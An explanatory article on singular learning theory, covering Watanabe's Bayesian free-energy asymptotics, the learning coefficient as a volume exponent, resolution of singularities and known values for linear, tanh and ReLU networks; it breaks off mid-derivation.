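# Singular learning theory: how it explains learning in neural networks, and why it assumes independent, identically distributed data

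## Why neural networks need a different theory of Bayesian learning

Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from the late 1990s onwards with tools from algebraic geometry, and neural networks are its best-known application. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings and updates it as examples arrive. Engineers instead train most networks by gradient descent, which moves a single setting step by step towards lower error. The theory's main results describe how fast the Bayesian learner's predictions improve and which parameter settings end up with most of the probability. These results assume that all examples, including test examples, are independent of one another and come from one fixed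 probability distribution.

### Bayesian learning in a one-parameter regression

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of a parameter w, which may be a single number or the billions of weights in a network. In regression, the model describes only the distribution of an output y given an input x, written p(y|x,w). A simple example is a straight line through the origin, where y equals wx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The prior φ(w) describes the learner's beliefs about w before seeing any data. In this example, it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

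Suppose three examples (x, y) arrive: (1, 2), (2, 3) and (−1, −1). The likelihood of w is the product of the densities that p(y|x,w) assigns to the three outputs. Its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per example, and each term, −log p(y|x,w), is the log loss of w on that example. For the line, the log loss is half the squared error, (y − wx)²/2, plus a constant. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior:

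posterior(w) ∝ φ(w) · p(y₁|x₁,w) · … · p(yₙ|xₙ,w)

With these three examples, the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 9/7, about 1.29, and standard deviation 1/√7, about 0.38. To predict a new output, the Bayesian learner averages p(y|x,w) over the whole posterior instead of using only the most probable w. At x = 2, the averaged prediction has mean 2.57 and variance 1.57. Noise contributes 1 to that variance, and uncertainty about w contributes the other 0.57.

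Judging such a learner requires a notion of the truth. Let q(x) be the law of the inputs and q(y|x) the true law of the outputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p is the average, under q, of log(q/p); it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Taking this divergence for each parameter gives the function on which the whole theory turns:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) ∫ q(y|x) log( q(y|x) / p(y|x,w) ) dy dx

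K(w) is the average excess log loss of w over the best parameter. It equals the divergence only if some parameter reproduces the truth exactly. For a true line of slope w₀ and inputs with mean square 1, K(w) = (w − w₀)²/2. Watanabe (2024) points out in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that such a regression model estimates q(y|x) but not q(x). The input distribution q(x) still weights the errors in K(w), so a large error in a region where inputs seldom fall adds little.

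Two further quantities measure success. The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that model and prior together assign to the n training examples:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) · p(y₁|x₁,w) · … · p(yₙ|xₙ,w) dw

Statisticians call the integral the marginal likelihood and use it to compare models. A low free energy means that the model, together with its prior, assigned high probability to the observed data. The generalisation error G_n measures how far the model's predictions for new data are from the truth. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the posterior-averaged prediction, with new inputs again weighted by q(x).

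All of this assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence makes the likelihood a product of the densities of the individual examples. Because the examples share a distribution, their average log loss approaches its expected value as the sample grows, and G_n measures how well the learner predicts new inputs from that same distribution. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) justifies the assumption using a theorem of de Finetti. A learner who writes down a prior and a product of densities already treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. By the theorem, the data in any infinite exchangeable sequence come independently from some unknown distribution q. This argument shows that the i.i.d. assumption is consistent with the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the data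 are exchangeable, and some data, such as successive frames of a video, are not.

### The classical picture

When n is large, the posterior is roughly proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nK(w)), so its form depends on the shape of K near the minimum. Classical statistics assumes two conditions that fix this shape. First, the model must be identifiable, meaning that different parameters give different distributions, so the best parameter w₀ is unique. Second, the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite at w₀, meaning that a small step in any direction changes the distribution. This matrix measures how sharply the predicted distribution changes as the parameters move, and its (i, j) entry is the average of (∂log p/∂wᵢ)(∂log p/∂wⱼ). If the model contains the truth, the matrix also gives the second derivatives of K at w₀, and K is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

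The exponential of −n times a quadratic bowl is a Gaussian whose width is of order 1/√n. This is almost exact for the line through the origin, where a hundred examples give a posterior of width about 0.1 and ten thousand give 0.01. With d parameters, the posterior fills a ball of radius of order n^(−1/2), whose prior volume is of order n^(−d/2). Minus the logarithm of that volume is (d/2) log n, which *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes as the penalty for not knowing w₀. In the regression's free energy, this term appears as ½ log(1 + x₁² + … + xₙ²), which grows like ½ log n. The average generalisation error in the classical case falls as d/(2n). *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) dates the proofs of these facts to between 1920 and 1940.

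Dropping every term that stays bounded leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = (total log loss of the best-fitting parameter) + (d/2) log n

Lower BIC scores are better, and each parameter adds half of log n to the score. Applied to a neural network, the rule gives absurd results. Take a classifier with a million parameters and 60,000 training images in ten classes. The penalty is about 5.5 million. A rule that guesses all ten classes with equal probability has no parameters, so its score is just its total log loss of 60,000 × log 10, about 138,000. BIC therefore ranks blind guessing far above a network that classifies every image correctly. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, trace this failure to the Gaussian approximation used to derive BIC, known as the Laplace approximation, which holds only for models that satisfy the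 two classical conditions. Neural networks do not satisfy them.

### Where networks break the classical conditions

A model that satisfies both conditions is regular; a model that violates either is singular. A network with one hidden unit is enough to see the violation. Let y = a·tanh(bx) plus noise of variance 1, and let the true output be zero, so that the data are pure noise. Then

K(a,b) = ½ a² ∫ q(x) tanh²(bx) dx

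This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal parameters form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. On the axis a = 0, away from the origin, a small change in a alters the output but a small change in b does not, so the Fisher matrix has a single non-zero entry. On the other axis, the roles of a and b are reversed. At the origin, every entry is zero. The classical formula divides by the square root of this matrix's determinant, which is zero at every optimal point.

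The posterior is shaped like the cross, extending along both axes as far as the prior allows, and it does not shrink to a point however much data there is. Its thickness across an axis is of order 1/√n, as in the classical case, except near the origin. There K is close to a²b²/2 for inputs with mean square 1, so along the diagonal a = b it rises only as a⁴/2, and the thickness is of order n^(−1/4). With ten thousand examples, that is about 0.1, compared with 0.01 for a regular model. A Gaussian cannot approximate this shape because its contours are ellipses. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023), which plots the posterior of a two-parameter tanh network under two different truths, calls such posteriors "decidedly not Gaussian".

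The shape of the posterior depends heavily on the true function. If the true function is tanh(x), only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are optimal, K is bowl-shaped around each, and the posterior becomes two Gaussian peaks. For this reason, writers define regularity slightly differently. In the 2022 review, Watanabe treats it as a relation between a truth and a model, whereas *The Loss Kernel* (2025) defines it at each parameter, by whether the Fisher matrix there is positive definite. Under both definitions, networks of practically every architecture are singular somewhere.

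The Gaussian approximation can also fail when the true parameter is only near a singularity. The online notes *Regular and Singular Models* simulate a mixture of two normal distributions of variance 1, one centred at 0 and the other at b, with a proportion a of the data coming from the second. The true values are a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The parameters are identifiable there and the Fisher matrix is positive definite, but the components overlap so heavily that telling them apart takes thousands of examples. With fewer examples, the posterior stretches along the curve where ab, the mean of the mixture, stays fixed.

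Larger networks have many more sources of degeneracy. *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 1999) works through the case of two hidden units, a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), again with a true output of zero. The optimal parameters satisfy ab + cd = 0 and ab³ + cd³ = 0, which together define six planes through the origin of the four-dimensional parameter space. On four of these planes each unit outputs zero by itself, and on the other two both units are active and their outputs cancel exactly.

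Some redundancies exist whatever the true distribution is. Exchanging two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent orderings, a number with 158 digits. These copies make the best parameter non-unique, but they are separate points, and K can still be a bowl around each of them. A dead unit, whose outgoing weights are all zero, is a bigger problem because its incoming weights can take any value. This gives the optimal set as many free directions as the unit has inputs. Duplicate units have a similar effect, because only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

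Networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, have a further symmetry. Multiplying the weights and bias that feed a unit by any positive number, and dividing the weights that leave it by the same number, doesn't change the network's output. Murfet and colleagues used this to prove that the Fisher matrix of such a network is degenerate at every parameter with at least one non-zero weight or bias feeding a hidden unit. A small rescaling leaves the output fixed, so one linear combination of the output's derivatives is zero, and the same combination of the Fisher matrix's rows is also zero.

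If rescaling were the only degeneracy, one could divide it out and use classical statistics with fewer parameters. Murfet acknowledges this in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a May 2024 podcast interview, and calls such generic symmetries boring. A different theory is needed because the amount of degeneracy varies across parameter space. In the tanh example, the crossing point is more degenerate than the rest of the axes, and if the true function is tanh(x), the optimal points are not degenerate at all. A single corrected parameter count cannot describe such a model. Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the geometry of K around its minima.

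Some evidence connects the redundancy with what networks can do. In *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) compare logistic regression, an S-shaped curve with two parameters, with a one-unit network that adds an offset and a scale to the same curve. Logistic regression is regular, but setting the network's scale to zero makes its two inner parameters irrelevant. They prove that whenever the average output in the data depends on the input, the best-fitting network has lower squared error than a constant prediction. They also prove that if a smooth model can express a constant and is identifiable there with an invertible Fisher matrix, then under mild conditions its best fit to some non-constant target is flat. For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, a probability of one half plus a small symmetric bump is such a target.

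Losing identifiability is therefore necessary for this kind of flexibility among such models, but not sufficient. For example, replacing wx with (w₁ + w₂)x makes the parameters redundant, but the line still fits the same data as before. The theorems also concern the best fit in the whole family with unlimited data, and do not show whether any training method finds it.

A sharper dispute concerns how much the exact singularities matter at realistic sample sizes. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* considers the same problem as above, a tanh network whose true output is zero, with 128 hidden units and 256 weights. It agrees that the bowl approximation fails, since every second derivative of the loss vanishes at the origin. But it argues that most ways of moving the weights change the output too little to detect with any realistic data set, and that the geometry of the exact singularity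 would govern the posterior only at astronomically large n. If this is right, the Gaussian approximation still fails, but the theory that replaces it has to account for nearly degenerate directions as well as exactly degenerate ones.

### Random labels and the failure of parameter counting

Machine learning researchers knew of the mismatch between parameter counts and performance before most of them had heard of singular models. In a well-known experiment published in 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained large networks on images with random labels, and the networks still reached zero training error. Levine recounts that they also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each represented by 3,072 numbers, that comes to 103,072 parameters, which is a small network by modern standards.

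Random labels contain nothing to generalise from, but the same architectures predict well on new images when they are trained on the true labels. The number of parameters and the range of functions the network can express are the same in both cases, so neither can explain why only one run generalises. An adequate explanation has to refer to the data. The learning coefficient λ does, because it depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence K, which involves the true distribution.

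Singularities do not by themselves refute the older theories of generalisation. Redundant parameters invalidate BIC, which counts parameters, but they do not affect bounds of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis type, which count the different labellings that a family of functions can produce, regardless of how many parameter settings give each function. Those bounds fail on large networks because, as the random-label experiment shows, the networks can produce every labelling of the training set, and a worst-case bound gives no useful guarantee for such a family. The experiment shows that a different theory is needed, but it does not support singular learning theory in particular.

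### How the theory arose and reached alignment research

Watanabe, then at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proved in the 1999 paper how the free energy of a non-identifiable model grows with the number of examples, provided the model contains the truth and depends analytically on its parameters. The proof used algebraic analysis, which studies functions through the differential equations they satisfy. To calculate the constants in the growth law for a particular model, Watanabe used Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolving singularities, which gives coordinates in which a complicated function like K becomes a simple product of powers. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (2000) reported that with a positive prior the free energy is far smaller than BIC implies. Watanabe gathered the results in two books, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning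 Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018).

For years, Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan, were the main people working on the theory, although statisticians elsewhere used some of its practical tools for comparing models. Liam Carroll, in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (2023), blamed its neglect among AI researchers on the difficulty of the algebraic geometry and on the theory's focus on Bayesian learning, which no one uses to train large networks.

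Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took an interest in singular learning theory around 2023. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told the podcast AXRP that Alexander Oldenziel prompted this by writing to ask what the theory could offer alignment. Murfet first answered that it had nothing to offer, but by mid-2023 had changed course and sketched a research programme. Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others developed it as developmental interpretability, which uses the theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training, by analogy with developmental biology. A week of public lectures that summer and Carroll's explanatory posts brought in a wider audience.

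In the alignment section of his 2024 review, Watanabe argues that without identifiability, a parameter has no uniquely determined role, so inspecting its value cannot show whether a network has learned what its designer intended.

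## The learning coefficient as a measure of volume

Call a parameter nearly optimal, to within a tolerance ε, if K(w) is less than ε. Let Vol(ε) be the prior probability of drawing such a parameter. Under a uniform prior, this is the nearly optimal share of parameter space. If K is analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near every point, then for small ε

Vol(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

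The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a positive constant. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many parameters remain nearly optimal even under a strict tolerance.

Both numbers depend only on K and the prior. K is an average over the true distribution, not over a sample, so defining them does not require independent examples. Independence matters once the theory connects this volume to a posterior computed from data. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes extending the theory beyond i.i.d. data as an open research direction.

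### Four examples

The table gives the volume for four simple functions, with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] for functions of one parameter and on [−1, 1]² for functions of two.

| K | Share with K < ε | Share at ε = 10⁻⁴ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 10% | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | (π/4) · ε | 0.008% | 1 | 1 |
| a²b² | ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

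The points where a² + b² is within ε of its minimum form a disc of radius √ε. For a²b², they form a thickened cross, which at ε = 10⁻⁴ has about 700 times the area of the disc.

The logarithm in the last row comes from the place where the arms of the cross meet. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the condition is |ab| < 0.01, so for each |a| above 0.01 it holds for every |b| below 0.01/|a|. Values of |a| from 0.1 to 1 contribute about 2.3% of the square. Those from 0.01 to 0.1 contribute the same amount, because the strip is ten times narrower but on average ten times taller. Values below 0.01 add the last 1%. Making √ε ten times smaller makes each of these contributions ten times smaller, but adds another tenfold range of |a|. The function a², whose optimal set is a single line, has the same λ but no logarithm, and at the same ε its region covers only 1% of the square.

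The cross also arises for the one-unit network a·tanh(bx) when the true output is zero. On a bounded set of parameters, the network's K lies between two positive multiples of a²b², so it also has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the true function is tanh(x) instead, λ is 1, half the number of parameters. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, including the distribution of the inputs, and not just on the architecture.

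In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ in terms of information. Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of the available space takes −log₂ V bits. When m is 1, halving a tolerance that is already small adds λ bits, which is one bit for the disc and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. The steepness of the valley does not affect this increase. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the nearly optimal share is 1% for w² and 0.1% for 100w², but halving the tolerance adds half a bit in both cases. Lau and colleagues also prove that λ, unlike ordinary measures of curvature, stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters.

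Restricting the volume to a small ball around one optimal parameter gives the local learning coefficient at that point, and the global λ is the smallest of the local values. Lau and colleagues give the example K = w₁²w₂⁴, whose optimal set is again a cross. The local value is 1/2 along the arm w₁ = 0 and 1/4 along the arm w₂ = 0, so λ is 1/4.

The law holds in the limit of small ε, and convergence can be slow. For a²b², λ is 0.5, but the slope of log Vol(ε) against log ε is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and only 0.47 at ε = 10⁻¹².

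### Resolution of singularities

Suppose K = u^(2k) and the prior density near zero is proportional to |u|^h. Then K < ε means |u| < ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating |u|^h over that range gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)), so the exponent is (h+1)/(2k). If K is a product of powers of several coordinates, the smallest of their exponents determines how the volume scales for small ε, and each additional coordinate with that same exponent multiplies the volume by a factor of log 1/ε.

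Most functions, including a² + b², are not products of powers. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that for any analytic K there is a change of coordinates w = g(u) that makes it one. The new coordinates usually come in several overlapping patches, called charts, and in each chart

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) · |g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|

Here |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, the factor by which the map stretches volume, and b(u) is positive. The learning coefficient is then

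λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

over all coordinates in all charts, leaving out those with k_j = 0. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that reach this minimum. Different changes of coordinates can resolve the same K, but as Watanabe's 2022 review explains, they all give the same λ and m. Because the exponents are whole numbers, λ is always rational. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold.

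The basic step is a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of directions through it. For K = a² + b², set a = u and b = uv, so that v is the slope b/a. Then K = u²(1 + v²), and the Jacobian is |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so rescaling u absorbs it. With 2k = 2 and h = 1, the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A second chart covers the vertical direction and gives the same value.

A model of two coins requires two blow-ups. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) describes a model of the number of heads when one of two coins is picked at random and tossed twice. Its three parameters are the bias of each coin and the probability of picking the first. If the true distribution is that of a fair coin, the model can match it with two fair coins, and the picking probability then has no effect. Near the point where both coins are fair and equally likely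 to be picked, K behaves like a² + b⁴, where a is essentially the average bias and b measures the difference between the two biases. Changing this difference without changing the average affects the probabilities only at second order, so K rises as the fourth power of b.

1. Set a = u and b = uv. Then K = u²(1 + u²v⁴) and the Jacobian is |u|, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1.
2. To cover the remaining direction, set a = uv and b = v. Then K = v²(u² + v²) and the Jacobian is |v|. The bracket is still zero at u = v = 0, so this point needs another blow-up.
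3. Set v = us in the chart from step 2. Then K = u⁴s²(1 + s²) and the total Jacobian is |u²s|. The coordinate u gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4, and s gives 1.
4. Set u = vt instead. Then K = v⁴(1 + t²) and the total Jacobian is v², which again gives 3/4.

The minimum is 3/4, and no chart attains it in more than one coordinate, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1 at this point. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

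The zeta function gives another route to the same numbers:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

This integral is finite for z above −λ and extends to a function on the complex plane that is infinite only at isolated points, called poles. The pole closest to zero lies at −λ, and its order is m. For a²b² on the square, the integral splits into two equal factors:

ζ(z) = (∫₀¹ a^(2z) da)² = 1/(2z + 1)²

The pole is at −1/2 and has order two, which confirms λ = 1/2 and m = 2. We can also recover the volume from ζ(z). It is the average of t^z, where t is the value of K at a parameter drawn from the prior. The density of t that produces this average is ¼ · t^(−1/2) · log(1/t). Integrating it from 0 to ε gives the exact formula in the table.

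Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one is generally impractical for large models. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the local λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. It starts from the Newton polygon, which is built by plotting each term aⁱbʲ as the point (i, j). For a² + b⁴, the line through (2, 0) and (0, 4) meets the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3), and λ is the reciprocal of 4/3, or 3/4. This method gives the wrong answer of 1 for (a + b)². The correct λ is 1/2, because the function is the square of a single coordinate if a + b is taken as that coordinate. The algorithm detects such cases and changes coordinates, and the paper proves that it needs only a bounded number of steps.

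The learning coefficient λ can be calculated exactly for small networks in which every layer squares its inputs and reuses one weight matrix with two free parameters. When the true output is zero, the values of λ for one to five layers are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. These are 3/4 divided by 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31, the number of times the weight matrix enters the output as a factor, counting the repeats caused by squaring. Adding layers makes the output flatter around the zero weights, although the number of parameters stays at two. Researchers can also use exact values like these to check the sampling methods that estimate λ in larger networks.

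### How λ depends on the model and the prior

In a regular model whose prior is positive at the best parameter, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the penalty in BIC. In a singular model with a positive prior, λ is at most d/2, because K rises at most quadratically around an optimal parameter inside the parameter space. The set K < ε therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to √ε and volume of order ε^(d/2). The bound falls to d₁/2 if fixing d₁ of the parameters makes the model optimal whatever values the others take. In the coin model, d₁ = 2, so this bound is 1, while the exact value of λ is 3/4.

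*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies how degeneracy lowers λ in polynomial networks, whose activation functions are powers. Let d be the number of parameters left after removing the exact symmetries of the architecture, such as rescaling. For a target that uses the whole architecture, λ is d/2 if the network's function responds at first order to all d parameters at every optimal setting. If it does so for only r of them at some interior optimal setting, λ is at most (d + r)/4. The set of functions that a network can express may also cross itself, like a figure of eight. Such a crossing leaves λ unchanged because λ depends only on the local shape of K, and each branch comes from its own region of parameter space, where K is an ordinary bowl apart from the symmetries.

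Replacing one positive, bounded prior with another changes the constant c but not λ. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice whose density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, can change λ because it is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that with this prior λ is at least d/2 in a singular model. In the one-unit tanh network with zero target, the Jeffreys density near the origin is proportional to |a| · |b|³, while K is still proportional to a²b². The two coordinates now give (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and λ is the smaller of these. It rises from 1/2 to 1 because the prior puts much less probability near the cross.

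If K is a sum of terms that depend on separate parameters with independent priors, their learning coefficients add. For a² + b², this gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. In *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, Aoyagi (2025) proves that if m is the multiplicity, m − 1 for the whole sum equals the total of m − 1 over its terms. When K is a product of such terms, λ is the smallest of the terms' coefficients. Hidden units that feed the same output cannot be treated as separate terms, because the error depends on their combined output.

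### Exact values for linear networks

Reduced-rank regression models y as ABx plus noise, where A and B are matrices. It is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. Deep linear networks multiply more matrices together. They can express only linear functions, but their parameters are redundant in the same way as those of other networks, and Aoyagi found λ and m exactly for any depth and layer widths. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) notes that the calculation assumes the true function is a linear map that the network can express.

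The table applies Aoyagi's formula to networks without biases in which every layer has width 100 and the true output is zero.

| Weight matrices | Parameters | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,333.5 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,525 |

With one matrix, the model is regular. With two, the optimal set consists of all pairs whose product AB is zero. In the largest piece of this set, B has rank 50 and A sends every output of B to zero. There are 7,500 independent directions leading off this piece, and λ is half that number, 3,750. λ is 2,525 for every network with more than 100 matrices.

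Aoyagi offers the decrease in λ with depth as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks work well. However, extra layers lower λ only when the true map's rank is below the maximum the network can express. If the true map has full rank, the same formula gives λ = 5,000 at every depth.

### Values and bounds for one hidden layer

Exact values are also available for tanh networks with one input, one output and no biases. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes the formula for H hidden units and a true output of zero, where s is the square root of H rounded down:

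λ = (H + s² + s)/(4s + 2)

One unit gives 1/2, as before, and two units give 2/3. In the two-unit case, the local value at a typical point on any of the six optimal planes is 1, so the 2/3 comes from the origin, where the planes meet. A network of 100 units has λ = 5, and one of 10,000 units has λ = 50, compared with d/2 = 10,000. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* uses a 128-unit network, for which the formula gives about 5.65, compared with d/2 = 128. It doesn't dispute the exponent's value, but it does dispute the exponent's relevance at realistic sample sizes.

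For networks with several inputs and outputs, the known results are mostly upper bounds on λ. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers a wide range of analytic activations and explains its bound as a shopping problem. Each hidden unit needed to represent the true function contributes half its number of weights to λ. The surplus units together contribute at most half the number of items that a shopper can buy, counting fractions of items. The shopper's budget is the number of input weights on the surplus units, and the shopper can buy at most as many items as those units have output weights. The prices are the powers that appear in the activation's power series: 1, 3, 5 and so on for tanh, or 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on for swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. At each price, the shop stocks one item for every pairing of an output with a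 product of inputs whose degree equals the price.

Take a tanh network with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, and suppose the true output is zero. The network has 1,000,000 input weights. λ is at most half the number of Taylor coefficients of the outputs that can be chosen before their degrees add up to more than 1,000,000, starting with the lowest degree. All 10,000 coefficients of degree 1 fit, and the remaining 990,000 leaves room for 330,000 of degree 3. That makes 340,000 coefficients, so λ is at most 170,000, whereas half the number of parameters, d/2, is 1,000,000.

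The arithmetic follows from a direct estimate of the volume. If δ = √ε and every input weight is smaller in size than δ^(1/3), the cubic and higher terms in the output are at most of order δ, whatever the output weights are. Each of the 10,000 linear terms must shrink by a further factor of δ^(2/3), which restricts the output weights in 10,000 directions. The resulting region has volume of order δ^(1,000,000/3 + 20,000/3) = δ^340,000 = ε^170,000.

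For tanh networks with one input, Kurumadani's bound agrees with the known exact values. But for reduced-rank regression with all widths equal to an even number d and a true output of zero, the bound is d²/2, a third more than the exact value of 3d²/8.

Watanabe uses bounds of this kind to compare two ways of training a wide network. If the input weights stay at random values and only the output weights change, the model is regular, and λ is 500,000 for the network above. If both sets of weights change, the paper gives an upper bound of about 13,737. That number comes from a formula for the limit in which the hidden layer grows while the number of inputs stays fixed, and with 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units are far too few for the formula to apply. Its derivation requires more hidden units than there are products of inputs up to a high degree, and there are already 171,700 products of degree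 three. At these sizes, the more general bound from which Watanabe starts gives 170,000, the same as Kurumadani's. The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds in this example, because training twice as many weights reduces λ to at most about a third. With many inputs and a single output, Watanabe's bound is no lower than the value for fixed input weights, so it does not show that training both sets reduces λ.

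### Analytic functions and ReLU networks

The volume law can fail if K is smooth but not analytic. The standard example is K(w) = exp(−1/w²) with K(0) = 0, which has all derivatives equal to zero at w = 0. On [−1, 1], the share of parameters with K < ε is 1/√(log 1/ε), about 33% at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 23% at ε = 10⁻⁸. This share shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε, so no positive λ describes it. Networks with tanh or swish activations and Gaussian noise avoid the problem when their inputs are bounded, because their K is analytic.

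A ReLU has a kink at zero, so the output of a ReLU network is not an analytic function of its weights. K can still have a suitable form because it averages over inputs. For a single unit a·ReLU(bx) with a true output of zero and inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, K is a constant multiple of a²b². If the inputs are not symmetric, the constant differs between positive and negative b. Watanabe's review covers this case too, since the theory requires only that K be an analytic function times a positive function. As long as inputs of both signs occur, λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

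Biases cause a more serious difficulty. If the inputs are bounded, a ReLU unit with a sufficiently negative bias outputs zero on all of them, and small changes to its weights do not affect the network's output. K can then be zero throughout a region of positive volume. An analytic function that is zero on such a region is zero everywhere in a connected parameter space, so K is not analytic. This degeneracy is stronger than in a tanh network. When the prior gives positive probability to these switched-off settings, adding surplus ReLU units does not raise the global λ.

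Aoyagi handles ReLU networks by deleting units that stay off near the optimal parameter and dividing the input space into regions according to which remaining units are active. The network is linear within each region. For one hidden layer, the units fall into groups. Each group has the learning coefficient of a two-matrix linear network with one additional input for the bias, and λ is the sum of these coefficients. Aoyagi divides the input space the same way for deeper ReLU networks but gives no formula for their λ.

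## How the posterior concentrates as data accumulate

Before any data arrive, λ describes how much prior probability lies near the optimal parameters. Watanabe's central theorem shows that the same number controls the free energy once the learner has seen n examples. Let L_n(w) be the average log loss of w on the training examples, and L(w) its expected value under the training distribution. If w₀ is an optimal parameter, then K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), and

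F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

The first term is the total training loss of an optimal parameter. The next two terms are the penalty for not knowing in advance where the optimal parameters lie. O_p(1) is a random remainder that is bounded in probability, meaning that for any confidence level, such as 99%, a single bound holds with that confidence at each sample size. For a regular model, the penalty reduces to BIC's (d/2) log n.

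### A heuristic from the volume law

The posterior is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−nL_n(w)). Dividing by the constant exp(−nL_n(w₀)) and replacing the sample average with its expected value gives φ(w) · exp(−nK(w)). A parameter with K far below 1/n keeps almost all of its prior weight, while one with K = 10/n keeps about 0.005%. The integral of this expression is therefore roughly the prior probability that K is below 1/n. By the volume law, that probability is about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and its negative logarithm is about λ log n − (m−1) log log n − log c.

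Two examples, a²b² and a² + b², show how accurate the approximation is. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1]² and n = 10,000, the integral of exp(−na²b²) is 0.050, and the share of the square where a²b² < 1/n is 0.056. For a² + b², both numbers are 0.000079. Each integral contributes minus its logarithm to the free energy, so a²b² adds 3.0 and a² + b² adds 9.5, although both models have two parameters.

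The sample size n also determines which features of K affect the posterior. Suppose K rises by only 10⁻⁶ when a parameter moves across the whole range of the prior. With 10,000 examples, the posterior hardly restricts that parameter, as if it had no effect. The posterior starts to restrict it noticeably only when n approaches a million. The objection in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* is that, for this reason, the volume where K is below about 1/n may not yet follow the limiting power law at a realistic n.

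### From the heuristic to a proof

The heuristic ignores sampling noise. The real posterior depends on K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀), which is the average over the training examples of the log density ratio

f(x,w) = log( p(x|w₀) / p(x|w) )

In regression, x stands for an input together with its output. The expected value of f is K(w). If its variance is also of order K(w), the sum nK_n(w) differs from nK(w) by about √(nK(w)). Most of the posterior lies where K is near 1/n. The sum and the noise are both of order 1 there, so the noise is never negligible. Where K is much larger than 1/n, the noise is small compared with the sum. This suggests that noise multiplies the integral by a random factor of bounded size, which would affect only the O_p(1) term.

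To make this precise, Watanabe writes

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · ξ_n(w)

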